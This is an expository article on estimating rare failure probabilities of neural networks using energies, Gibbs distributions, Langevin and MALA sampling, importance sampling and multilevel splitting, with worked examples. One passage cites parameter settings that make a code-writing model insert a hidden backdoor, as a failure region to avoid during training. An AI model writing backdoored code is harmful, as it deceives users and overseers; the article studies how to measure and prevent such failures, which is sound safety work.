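# Estimating the probability of model failures by Langevin sampling from an energy

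## Energies, Gibbs distributions and the problem of rare failures

Rare-failure estimation measures how often a trained model does something it must not do, when such failures are too rare to count. One family of methods uses concepts from statistical physics. An energy function assigns an energy to each possible case, and a formula converts these energies into probabilities. The failure probability is the total probability of the cases where the model fails. These methods explore the resulting distribution with Langevin samplers, which combine moves toward lower energy with random noise.

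Small probabilities matter at scale. A service that answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in a billion fails about once a day. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study language model events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, partly because the models are widely deployed.

### From energy to probability

An energy function U gives each point x a single number, U(x). The Gibbs distribution μ (also known as the Boltzmann distribution) has the density

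μ(x) = exp(−βU(x)) / Z.

Probability falls as energy rises, and the inverse temperature β sets how steeply. If the energies of two points differ by 1, the higher-energy point has 37% of the density of the other at β = 1, and 0.0045% at β = 10. A larger β therefore concentrates the distribution around the lowest energies.

The partition function Z is the integral of exp(−βU(x)) over the whole space, and dividing by it makes the total probability equal to 1. Adding a constant to U multiplies both exp(−βU(x)) and Z by the same factor, so only differences in energy affect the probabilities. Song and Kingma (2021) explain in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* that U can be almost any function, including a large neural network, but that the integral Z then usually has no tractable solution. Approximating Z by summing over a grid is also infeasible in high dimensions. A colour image of 32 by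 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so a grid with only ten values for each number has 10³⁰⁷² points.

The failure region F is the set of points at which the model does what it must not do. Its mass, the probability that μ assigns to it, is a ratio of two integrals:

μ(F) = Z_F / Z, where Z_F is the integral of exp(−βU(x)) over F alone.

Z has a textbook formula for some energies. For example, if μ is Gaussian noise with variance 1/β in each of d coordinates, then Z = (2π/β)^(d/2). This formula does not give Z_F, because the boundary of F depends on the decisions of a neural network.

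### Where the failure region lies, and where the energy comes from

A "point" can be an input. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes an image x₀ that a classifier labels correctly, and random perturbations of it. With Gaussian noise, the energy is the squared distance from x₀ divided by twice the noise variance (taking β = 1), and F contains every noisy version of the image that the classifier labels differently.

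It can also be an output. In *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch (2019) trained a network to give low energy to images like those in standard photo collections, then generated new images by Langevin sampling. F in such a system could be the set of images it must never generate, though they were not studying failures.

Parulekar and Liu define F as a set of a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes between input and output. They use the vector from which the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and F contains every value of this vector for which one chosen token gets the highest score.

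Finally, F can consist of parameter settings. Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding unsafe sets when training with Langevin Dynamics*, treats noisy training as random motion through the space of a model's parameters, with the training loss as the energy. One of his examples of F is the set of parameter settings that make a code-writing model write code with a hidden backdoor.

The mass μ(F) is a failure rate per image for noisy images, but for parameters it is the chance that training ends with a bad model. That chance doesn't measure how often a bad model would misbehave.

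They also differ in how far the energy can be trusted. For noise around an image, the analyst specifies U directly, and the only doubt is whether real disturbances resemble that noise. Du and Mordatch learn their energy from data, with training that lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the sampler draws. A mass computed from it describes the fitted distribution, which may differ most from the real one where training images are scarce, and rare failures tend to lie there. Parulekar and Liu also fit their distribution over activations, and they note that the theoretical guarantee for their estimator holds only up to the mismatch between the fitted distribution and the true one. For Oberman, the loss is given, but the claim that training samples from exp(−βU) is an idealisation. It assumes continuous time and equal noise in all directions, whereas ordinary training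 moves in discrete steps with uneven noise.

### Why counting does not work

The obvious method is naive sampling: draw n independent points from μ, run the model on each, and report the fraction that fail. Write p for μ(F). Each draw contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the average of n draws has variance p(1 − p)/n. What counts for a small probability is the error relative to p itself:

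relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(pn)) ≈ 1/√(pn).

The expected number of failures in the sample is pn, and an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. That takes 10⁸ draws when p = 10⁻⁶ and 10¹¹ when p = 10⁻⁹. At a thousand model runs per second, those draws would take 28 hours and a little over three years. Bai and colleagues also derive that the sample size must grow in proportion to 1/p.

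Often the test ends with no failures. The observed fraction is then zero, which is useless as an estimate, but the sample still gives an upper bound. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. This is the "rule of three", which says that after n trials without a failure, 3/n is an upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate. Claiming a rate of "less than one in a million" at this confidence level therefore requires three million trials without a failure.

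Medicine has relied on this rule for decades. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess treatments, recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns against reading "zero events detected" as proof that a drug does not cause the suspected harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. It also notes that using the limit to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in trials can make a side effect look more common than it is if the trial was small. The bound depends only on the number of tests, so a very safe model and a mediocre one get the same 3/n if both pass the same n tests.

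### Langevin dynamics

Naive sampling presupposes that someone can draw from μ in the first place. With Gaussian noise this is trivial. With a neural network as the energy it is not, and Langevin dynamics fills the gap. In continuous time the motion obeys

dX = −∇U(X) dt + σ dW.

Here −∇U points downhill in energy, W is Brownian motion (the limit of many tiny independent kicks), and σ is the noise level. Over time, the distribution of the position X converges to the Gibbs distribution with β = 2/σ².

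The reason is that two flows of probability balance. The downhill pull moves probability at the rate −μ∇U, and the noise moves it from dense places to sparse ones at the rate −(σ²/2)∇μ. If μ is proportional to exp(−2U/σ²), then ∇μ equals −(2/σ²)μ∇U, so the second flow becomes +μ∇U and the two cancel everywhere. Z doesn't affect the motion because it is a constant and its gradient is zero. Song and Kingma explain that this is why Langevin methods suit energies with intractable partition functions. During mixing, the sampler's distribution becomes independent of its starting point and approaches μ. How long this takes depends on the shape of the energy.

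A computer has to move in steps of some finite size h:

x_new = x − h∇U(x) + √(2h/β) ξ,

with a fresh standard Gaussian number ξ for each coordinate at each step. This is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. Its flaw shows up in the simplest possible case, the one-dimensional energy U(x) = x²/2 with β = 1. The Gibbs distribution is then the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is x, and with h = 0.5 the update becomes

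x_new = x/2 + ξ.

Suppose the chain has settled and its variance is v. Halving x divides the variance by four and the noise adds 1, so v = v/4 + 1, which gives v = 4/3. The sampler therefore converges to the wrong distribution. Vempala and Wibisono (2019), in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, show more generally that for a Gaussian target with variance 1/α, the chain's variance settles at 1/(α(1 − hα/2)) if the step size h is below 2/α. For larger steps, the chain never settles.

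A variance that is one third too large might be tolerable for estimating an average, but it badly distorts the probability of a rare event. A standard Gaussian exceeds 5 with probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, while a Gaussian with variance 4/3 exceeds it with probability 7.45 × 10⁻⁶, 26 times as often. Cutting the step to h = 0.01 reduces the overestimate to about 7%, but each new position then keeps 99% of the old one, so the chain needs far more steps to produce nearly independent draws.

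### The Metropolis correction

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) removes the bias without shrinking the step to nothing. It treats the Langevin update as a proposal z and then decides whether to move there. Let q(x→z) be the density with which a Langevin step from x lands on z. In the form that Dwivedi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Log-concave sampling*, set out, the chain accepts z with probability

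min{1, μ(z) q(z→x) / (μ(x) q(x→z))}

and otherwise stays at x. Z cancels from the ratio. The two q terms are there because the downhill pull makes a step in one direction more likely than its reverse, and without them the test would count that pull twice.

For the quadratic energy with h = 0.5, the acceptance probability simplifies to min{1, exp((x² − z²)/8)}. The three steps below start from x = 3 and use the same noise with and without the acceptance test.

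| Step | Noise ξ | Unadjusted position | MALA proposal | Acceptance probability | Random number | MALA position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 | any | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| 3 | −1.1 | 0.175 | −0.15 | 1 | any | −0.15 |

In step 1 the proposal is 3/2 + 0.4 = 1.9, which is closer to the centre, so the chain accepts it. In step 2 the proposal is further out, and the acceptance probability is exp((3.61 − 6.50)/8) = 0.70. A random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 0.82, which is above 0.70, so the chain stays at 1.9 and this value is recorded a second time. In step 3 the two chains start from different places, and the same noise takes them to different positions. Over a long run, occasionally rejecting outward moves removes exactly the surplus third of the variance. However, MALA must evaluate the energy as well as its gradient,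 and a rejected step leaves the chain where it was.

### A perfect sampler still leaves the problem unsolved

Even if MALA has mixed and each draw follows μ exactly, counting the draws that land in F is still naive sampling. The relative error is 1/√(pn) at best, and usually larger because successive draws are correlated. For the event X > 5 under a standard Gaussian, only about one draw in 3.5 million is a failure.

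One could instead confine the sampler to F by rejecting every move that leaves it. This yields many failures, in the right proportions relative to each other, and they may be very instructive. But they carry no information about how much mass F has, which is what the analyst wants to know. The sampler uses only ratios of densities and gradients of their logarithms. Normalising constants drop out of both, which makes Langevin sampling feasible but also removes the normalising constant Z_F.

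To estimate the probability of failure, a method has to relate the whole distribution to the part inside F. Multilevel splitting uses a chain of conditional probabilities, each large enough to estimate by counting samples, and importance sampling uses weighted samples.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from another distribution g, under which failures are common, and corrects for the switch. The identity behind it takes one line. Writing 1_F(x) for the function that is 1 inside F and 0 outside,

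μ(F) = ∫ 1_F(x) μ(x) dx = ∫ 1_F(x) (μ(x)/g(x)) g(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average under g. So the estimate is the mean of 1_F(x)w(x) over n draws from g, with weights w(x) = μ(x)/g(x). It is unbiased as long as g gives positive density to every part of F that has mass under μ. Its variance is

(1/n) × (∫_F μ(x)²/g(x) dx − p²).

The integral is large when μ is much greater than g in parts of F, so the danger is that g gives some failures too little probability. The ideal g is μ restricted to F and divided by p. Every weight then equals p and the variance is zero, but constructing this g requires already knowing p, the quantity being estimated.

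The Gaussian tail shows how much a rough substitute can achieve. Let μ be the standard Gaussian, let F be the set x > 5, and let g be a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on 5. Half of all draws now land in F, and the weight is

w(x) = exp(−x²/2 + (x − 5)²/2) = exp(12.5 − 5x).

Four draws might be 5.2, 4.3, 6.1 and 4.8. The second and fourth are outside F and contribute zero. The first and third have weights 1.37 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The mean of the four contributions is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the true value is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate is this close partly by luck, because the relative standard error with four draws is about 120%.

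Completing the square in the variance integral gives the error for any n. The integral equals 5.49 × 10⁻¹³ (e²⁵ times the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds 10), which is 6.68 times p². The relative standard error is therefore √(5.68/n), so 10% accuracy takes about 570 draws, compared with 350 million for naive sampling.

Moving the Gaussian to the most likely failure point works well when F lies entirely beyond a flat boundary through that point, as it does if F is convex. Bai and colleagues describe what happens in other cases. If the example is changed so that x < −5 also counts as failure, the true probability doubles to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. With g still centred on 5, the estimator remains unbiased, but a draw below −5 has a probability of about 10⁻²³ and would carry a weight of at least 10¹⁶. No such draw appears in any real run, so the estimate settles at half the true probability,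 and the spread of the observed weights does not reveal the error. Bai and colleagues instead use a mixture of Gaussians, one at each of the locally most likely failure points, which they find by an exhaustive form of optimisation. Their method applies to Gaussian inputs and piecewise linear models, which include many common neural networks.

The weights also depend on Z, through μ. If Z is unknown, the analyst can estimate it from the same draws, but then g must cover both F and the bulk of μ. A Gaussian centred on 5 would give a very poor estimate of Z when nearly all of μ's mass lies within 3 of zero.

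### The Gaussian shell

In many dimensions, a standard Gaussian has almost no mass near its centre, where the energy is lowest, although in one dimension most of its mass is there. Let x have d independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so ‖x‖² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The length ‖x‖ is therefore close to √d, with a standard deviation of about √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.71, whatever the dimension. For a small colour image with d = 3,072 values, a typical draw has length 55.4, give or take 0.7.

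The centre is still the single most probable point, but the surface area of a sphere of radius r grows like rᵈ⁻¹, and this growth outweighs the falling density until r reaches about √d. At inverse temperature β, the energy ‖x‖²/2 gives a shell of radius √(d/β). Oberman relies on the same phenomenon for training. With a strongly convex loss (one that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount), the parameters end up on a thin shell around the minimum.

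The shell also makes importance sampling much more sensitive to a mismatch between the distribution sampled and the target. Let μ be the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and let g be the same except for a variance of 1.1 in every coordinate. The two would be almost the same in one dimension, but here g has its shell at radius 58.1, almost four standard deviations outside the shell of μ. The mean square of the importance weights is 1.1/√1.2, or 1.0042, for one coordinate and about 340,000 for all 3,072. Estimating even the total mass of μ, which is 1, to within 10% would therefore take about 34 million draws from g.

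## Image classifiers under random noise

A classifier that recognises a photograph will usually still recognise it after a little random noise is added. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated how often such noise changes the classifier's label. They take an image x₀ and shift every pixel by an independent random amount between −ε and ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The energy U is constant inside a box around x₀ and infinite outside it. The distribution μ is therefore uniform over the box, and μ(F) is the fraction of the box's volume in which the classifier gives a different label.

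Formal verification tools check only whether the box contains any failing input. For a large network, this check often requires too much computation, and finding that a failing input exists doesn't show whether the network fails on half the box or a billionth of it.

The network computes a score zᵢ(x) for every class i and picks the class with the highest. If c is the label of the clean image, the failure score is the lead of the strongest rival over c:

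s(x) = max zᵢ(x) − z_c(x), with the maximum over all classes i other than c.

If a digit classifier gives the correct label "7" a score of 12 and the highest-scoring wrong label a score of 5, then s is the difference 5 − 12 = −7. The classifier fails when s ≥ 0. Naive sampling uses only the sign of s, but splitting also uses its size, which measures how close a correctly classified image is to being misclassified.

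### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting in 1951, for estimating how many particles get through a barrier. Choose rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. An image can only reach the last threshold if it also reaches all the earlier ones, so

μ(F) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Each factor can be large enough to estimate by counting. The adaptive version picks the thresholds as it runs:

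1. Draw N noisy images from μ, called particles, and compute s for each.
2. Set the threshold at the score that a fraction ρ of the particles reach, or at 0 if that score is already positive. Record the fraction of particles at or above the threshold.
3. Discard the other particles and refill the population to N by copying survivors at random.
4. Move each copy M times. Every move proposes a small random step and accepts it only if the new image is still inside the box and its score is still at or above the threshold.
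5. Compute the new scores and go back to step 2. When the threshold has reached 0, multiply the recorded fractions.

The rule in step 4 is the Metropolis test for a flat distribution, where the ratio of densities is 1 inside the permitted region and 0 outside. Without these moves, the population would consist of exact copies, and the next threshold would give no new information.

Here is a small made-up run with ten particles and ρ = 0.2.

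| Round | Scores of the ten particles | Threshold | Fraction | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.1, −8.4, −7.9, −7.7, −7.2, −6.8, −6.1, −5.5, −4.0, −3.2 | −4.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −3.9, −3.7, −3.4, −3.3, −2.9, −2.6, −2.2, −1.8, −1.1, −0.6 | −1.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −1.0, −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.5, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.012 |

In round 3 the second-highest score is 0.3, which is above 0, so the threshold stops at 0. Three particles reach it, and the estimate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.012.

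Webb and colleagues mostly used ρ = 0.1, so ten levels correspond to a probability of 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰. If the particles at each level were independent, the relative variance with K levels and N particles would be about K(1 − ρ)/(ρN). For ten levels and 10,000 particles this is 0.009, a relative standard error of 9.5%. With M = 1,000 moves per particle, the run takes about 10⁸ evaluations of the network, while naive sampling would need about 10¹² for the same accuracy. The number of evaluations needed for splitting grows with the number of levels, and so with the logarithm of 1/p, where p = μ(F).

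If the box contains no failing input, the thresholds keep approaching zero indefinitely. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the run and return zero once the running product falls below a chosen floor. In one experiment the floor was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A returned zero means that the estimate fell below the floor, but it does not prove that the true probability did.

### Comparison with naive sampling

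Webb and colleagues first used a network small enough for formal verification. It has six inputs and classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. Of its 500 properties, 172 can be violated. Splitting found a violation for each of these and returned a probability of zero for the 328 that cannot be violated. Naive sampling with 10¹⁰ draws found no violations for eight of the 172, so by the rule of three their failure probabilities are probably below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds and a naive run about 3 minutes.

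The smaller networks had two hidden layers of 256 units and were trained on MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 3,072 numbers). They were tested on ten images at several noise widths. Naive sampling used 5 × 10⁹ draws and took about twenty minutes per estimate, while splitting took a few minutes. The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough to count. On MNIST, splitting was acceptably accurate with 250 moves per level and highly accurate with 1,000. CIFAR-10, with about four times as many dimensions, needed more moves. The largest network was a DenseNet with about two million parameters, trained on the 100-class version of CIFAR. Memory limited that run to 300 particles. Splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate, and naive sampling took about an hour for 5 million draws.

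If sampling at every level were perfect, a larger ρ would reduce the variance. In practice, Webb and colleagues found that larger values biased the estimates for rarer events, and that 0.1 was a better compromise than 0.25 or 0.5. Imperfect moves are a likely reason, because errors carry over from each level to the next and a larger ρ requires more levels. A probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six levels at ρ = 0.1 but twenty at ρ = 0.5. They could measure this bias only for failure probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, because the naive estimates were too noisy below that. The agreement with naive sampling is good evidence that the method's estimates are accurate for moderately rare failures, but the method is meant for much rarer ones.

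### Replacing thresholds with a temperature

The moves in step 4 are in random directions, and in 784 dimensions very few directions raise the score much. Webb and colleagues suggested Langevin moves as an improvement, but these don't suit hard thresholds. The energy is flat wherever s is above the threshold and infinite below it, so its gradient can't guide the moves.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, replaced the thresholds with a smooth penalty. They define

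V(x) = max{−s(x), 0},

which is zero in the failure region and otherwise equals the lead that the correct class still has. For the "7" above, V is 7. They then use a family of Gibbs distributions,

μ_β(x) = exp(−βV(x)) μ(x) / Z_β.

Here β multiplies only the penalty V and leaves the original noise as it is. At β = 0 the distribution is μ itself, and Z₀ = 1. As β grows, points outside F lose probability in proportion to how far they are from failing. In the limit only F remains, so the partition function tends to the number that the analyst wants:

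Z_∞ = μ(F).

Langevin sampling cannot measure a partition function directly, but it can measure the ratio of two. If β′ is larger than β, then

Z_β′ / Z_β = the average of exp(−(β′ − β)V(x)) over draws from μ_β.

Multiplying these ratios from β = 0 upwards gives μ(F). The ratios correspond to the conditional probabilities in splitting, except that each particle contributes a weight between 0 and 1 instead of either 0 or 1.

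In the earlier example, x follows a standard Gaussian and failures occur at x > 5. Below 5, V(x) = 5 − x and μ_β is a Gaussian centred on β, so each increase of β by 1 moves the bulk of the distribution one unit closer to F.

| Step | Ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| β from 0 to 1 | 0.0111 | 1.11 × 10⁻² |
| β from 1 to 2 | 0.0302 | 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ |
| β from 2 to 3 | 0.0811 | 2.72 × 10⁻⁵ |
| β from 3 to 4 | 0.201 | 5.46 × 10⁻⁶ |
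| β from 4 to 5 | 0.394 | 2.15 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fraction of μ₅ inside F | 0.133 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ |

At β = 5, 13% of the distribution already lies in F, so counting the samples in F gives the last factor without raising β to infinity. The product of all the factors equals the known tail probability.

In the actual algorithm, a population of particles estimates each ratio. After each increase of β, a particle survives with a probability proportional to its weight, and copies of survivors replace the rest. The particles then move by MALA or by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For MALA the total energy is −log μ(x) + βV(x). Tit and colleagues express the noise in Gaussian coordinates, where −log μ(x) is ‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, and convert each coordinate to uniform noise before adding it to the image. Outside F the Langevin proposal is therefore

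x_new = x − hx + hβ∇s(x) + √(2h) ξ.

The term −hx pulls the particle back towards typical noise. The term hβ∇s(x) pushes it in the direction that most increases the rival's lead. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes this gradient efficiently. The Metropolis test then keeps μ_β as the target. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives each particle a random velocity and follows its motion under the same forces for several small steps before a single accept-or-reject test. With only one step, it reduces to MALA.

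If β rises too fast, a few particles carry nearly all the weight. To prevent this, Tit and colleagues monitor the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals N when all weights w are equal and 1 when a single particle dominates, and raise β until it falls to a chosen fraction α of N. In the Gaussian example, the fraction after a first step to β is exp(−β²), so α = 0.85, their setting for the neural networks, would allow a first step only to β = 0.40. The unit steps in the table are coarser than the algorithm would take.

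### How many model calls the gradient saves

Tit and colleagues compared a tempered algorithm using Hamiltonian, MALA or random moves with Webb's splitting method. They counted calls to the network, with each gradient counting as two. On a linear test problem with a known failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the gradient methods (Hamiltonian and MALA) did better with few calls but lost their advantage with many. At 10⁻¹², they were clearly better even with larger budgets.

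They then tested three trained networks. The table gives their reference estimates of the failure probability p and the average number of naive draws needed to get the first failure, 1/p. The MNIST network has two hidden layers of 200 units. The other two are standard ImageNet classifiers, MobileNetV2 with about 3.4 million parameters and ResNet18 with about 11 million. Both take inputs with about 150,000 dimensions at their usual resolution.

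| Network | Noise width ε | Failure probability | Naive draws per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.18 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 million |
| MNIST network | 0.15 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.13 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 31 billion |
| ResNet18 | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 91 million |

The runs on MobileNetV2 used between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand calls, so even the largest needed far fewer calls than naive sampling would need to find one failure. Each ImageNet estimate is for a single image, so the table doesn't show which of the two networks is more robust.

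For the MNIST image at ε = 0.15, Webb's splitting method needed at least 500 moves per level before its average estimate reached the reference value. The Hamiltonian version needed ten moves per level, and its estimates scattered much less. Each Hamiltonian move uses several gradients, however, so the saving in calls is smaller than the difference in moves. With fewer moves, Webb's method returned probabilities that were far too low, and on ResNet18 it returned zero even in its longest runs with the most particles. The tempered algorithm with random moves also tended to underestimate on MNIST and MobileNetV2. It differs from the gradient versions only in its moves, so their improvement over it can be attributed to the gradient. MALA did slightly better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST, though it is the simpler method. Tit and colleagues suspect that their automatic tuning chose the number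 of Hamiltonian steps poorly.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to splitting because the MNIST runs at ε = 0.15 with 200 or more moves used only 8 or 16 particles, of which about one survives each level at ρ = 0.1. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 particles on the same kind of image. Some of the scatter must come from the small populations.

The reference values are also less independent than they look. For MNIST at ε = 0.15, the value comes from 200 repetitions of the Hamiltonian method itself, with 4,096 particles and 200 moves. The other methods approach the same value as their runs get longer, which is reassuring, but there is no independent count of failures to check it against. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, naive sampling at a thousand runs per second would take over 100,000 years to find its first failure.

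### Why exact counting is not an alternative

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies how to count exactly how many inputs in a given region make a network violate a safety property. Its exact algorithm uses a formal verification tool to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If the box contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. When every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the algorithm adds up the volumes of the unsafe pieces.

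This takes too long for all but tiny networks. With two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the count took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours. Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete. An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the corresponding #P problem is to count the solutions. They turn a logical formula into a network so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast method for counting a network's violating inputs exactly would therefore also quickly count the satisfying assignments of any such formula, which almost all computer scientists consider impossible.

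Approximating p to within a relative error is also hard. An algorithm that always came within a factor of two of p could distinguish zero from any positive value, so it could decide whether a violation exists, which is an NP-complete problem. Therefore no sampler, with or without gradients, can be both fast and guaranteed this accurate for every network. A fast sampler can have a guarantee only if we assume something about the network or bound the absolute error instead.

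CountingProVe, the approximate method in the same work, allows an absolute error. It repeatedly cuts the region in two and keeps a random half until the exact counter can handle what is left, then scales the result back up. It also divides each result by 2^0.02, so by Markov's inequality, a single result overestimates the true rate with a probability below 2^−0.02, or 98.6%. The method repeats this procedure 350 times and reports the smallest result, which is too high only if all 350 are. This happens with a probability below 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Applying the procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on violations.

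For one of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, Marzari and colleagues obtained an interval from 2.35% to 5.22% in four hours. This is informative for a network that fails on several per cent of a region. But because of the shrinking, the upper end of the interval averages at least 1.4% even for a network that never fails, so the method cannot certify a probability of 10⁻¹⁰.

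*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster method, ε-ProVe, which draws n random points from a box. It labels the box safe if all the points are safe, labels it unsafe if all are unsafe, and otherwise splits it. If more than a fraction 1 − R of a box were unsafe, the chance of drawing n safe points would be below Rⁿ. With R = 99.5% and n = 3,500, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per box, small enough for the guarantee to hold across ten thousand boxes at once with 99.9% confidence. On one of the two-input networks, ε-ProVe found 78.5% of the region to be safe in 0.4 seconds. An exact count gave 79.1% and took 234 minutes.

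ε-ProVe guarantees that at most 0.5% of each "safe" box is unsafe. This guarantee follows the same logic as the rule of three, so lowering the 0.5% to 10⁻¹⁰ at the same confidence would take over 10¹¹ samples per box. ε-ProVe also guarantees that it finds at least a fraction ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the safe volume, where d is the number of inputs and k measures how coarse the safe regions are compared with the smallest box. For k = 100, this fraction is 96% with two inputs and about one ten-millionth with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

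Marzari, Bicego and colleagues proposed a successor in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2026). It uses random forests to generate candidate regions, then refines them by further sampling. Like its predecessor, it offers statistical guarantees on the regions' purity and coverage instead of exact results.

### Families of particles and lost failure regions

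Splitting can be useful without a guarantee, but its errors are hard to see from the output, partly because many particles share ancestors. At ρ = 0.1, each survivor leaves about ten copies. If 10,000 particles pass through ten levels and all copies have equal chances at each, on average only about 170 of the original particles have descendants at the end. This does no harm if the moves are long enough to erase the starting point. Otherwise, the final population consists of a few families of near-duplicates, and the formula for independent particles understates the error. Webb and colleagues reduced the problem by moving every particle at every level, whereas the standard algorithm moves only the new copies.

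Separate failure regions are more dangerous. Suppose that 10% of the noise passes the first threshold, and that this 10% falls into two areas between which the particles cannot move. Area A holds 99.9% of it and area B holds 0.1%. A point in A has a chance of 10⁻⁹ of lying in F, and a point in B has a chance of 10⁻⁵. The true failure probability is

0.1 × (0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁵) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹,

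and about ten elevenths of it comes from B. A run with 300 particles, as in the DenseNet experiment, keeps 30 at the first threshold. With 97% probability none of them is in B, and the run reports about 10⁻¹⁰, which is eleven times too low. In most of the remaining runs one survivor is in B. That area then seems to hold a thirtieth of the population instead of a thousandth, and the estimate comes out thirty times too high.

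The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all runs is correct, but nearly every single run gives an underestimate. Repeating the run doesn't reliably expose this error. There is a 41% chance that 30 runs would all miss B, and their estimates would then be very close together. Webb and colleagues report barely visible error bars from 30 runs, but such close agreement shows only that the runs found the same regions. Even with 10,000 particles, 37% of single runs would lose B at the first threshold.

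Tit and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased too, but their proof takes the sequence of β values as given, whereas the program chooses it from the particles. They attribute the low estimates in their plots to high variance with occasional very large values, which is the pattern in the example. Gradient moves help particles reach the failure region they are moving toward, but the moves are still local. At high β, the space between two failure regions has very little probability, so a Langevin chain rarely crosses it. Bai and colleagues avoid this problem by searching exhaustively for likely failure points. However, their optimisation has to represent the on-off states of the network's units as integer variables, and the number of these variables grows with the size of the network.

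In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-picked score that guides the particles with a measure of how close an input's internal representation is to those of known failures. For misclassified MNIST digits, they report an average error 400 to 500 times lower than that of subset simulation (the engineers' name for this kind of splitting), which systematically overestimated the failure probability in their tests. The true values came from dense naive sampling, so the comparison covers only failures common enough to be counted that way. The new score also requires labelled failures in advance, and it may not detect a failure region that has no known examples.

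Wang and colleagues add a bound that remains valid whichever level the analyst stops at. By Ville's inequality, if each level's fraction is not too high on average, then with 95% probability the running estimate never exceeds the corresponding true probability by more than a factor of 20. This gives a lower limit on the true failure probability, but a safety case needs an upper limit, and a run that has lost area B easily satisfies the bound. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the same product of conditional probabilities to the responses of language models.

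### The choice of noise

Even a perfect estimate of μ(F) holds only for the chosen μ, and for image noise μ(F) is extremely sensitive to that choice. In the MNIST experiments of Tit and colleagues, widening the noise by 20%, from ε = 0.15 to ε = 0.18, raised the failure probability by a factor of about 600 million, from 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Nobody knows the noise of a real camera well enough to choose between these two widths. Reporting a single probability to two digits therefore gives a false impression of precision, and it is more honest to plot the probability against noise width, as Webb and colleagues do.

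The width also affects whether training seems to help. Webb and colleagues estimated failure probabilities for 50 test images while an MNIST network went through 100 rounds of training. The training method, by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, protects against shifts of up to 0.1 per pixel. The network became more robust at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.3 its robustness began to fall after about 20 rounds, a decline that testing only at 0.2 would have missed.

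Independent noise in every pixel is a narrow model of what goes wrong with photographs. Fog, motion blur or a dirty lens changes neighbouring pixels together, so the failure probability under independent noise is a poor guide to how often they cause failures. It is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who needs only one failing input and can search for it even if the region of failing inputs is small.

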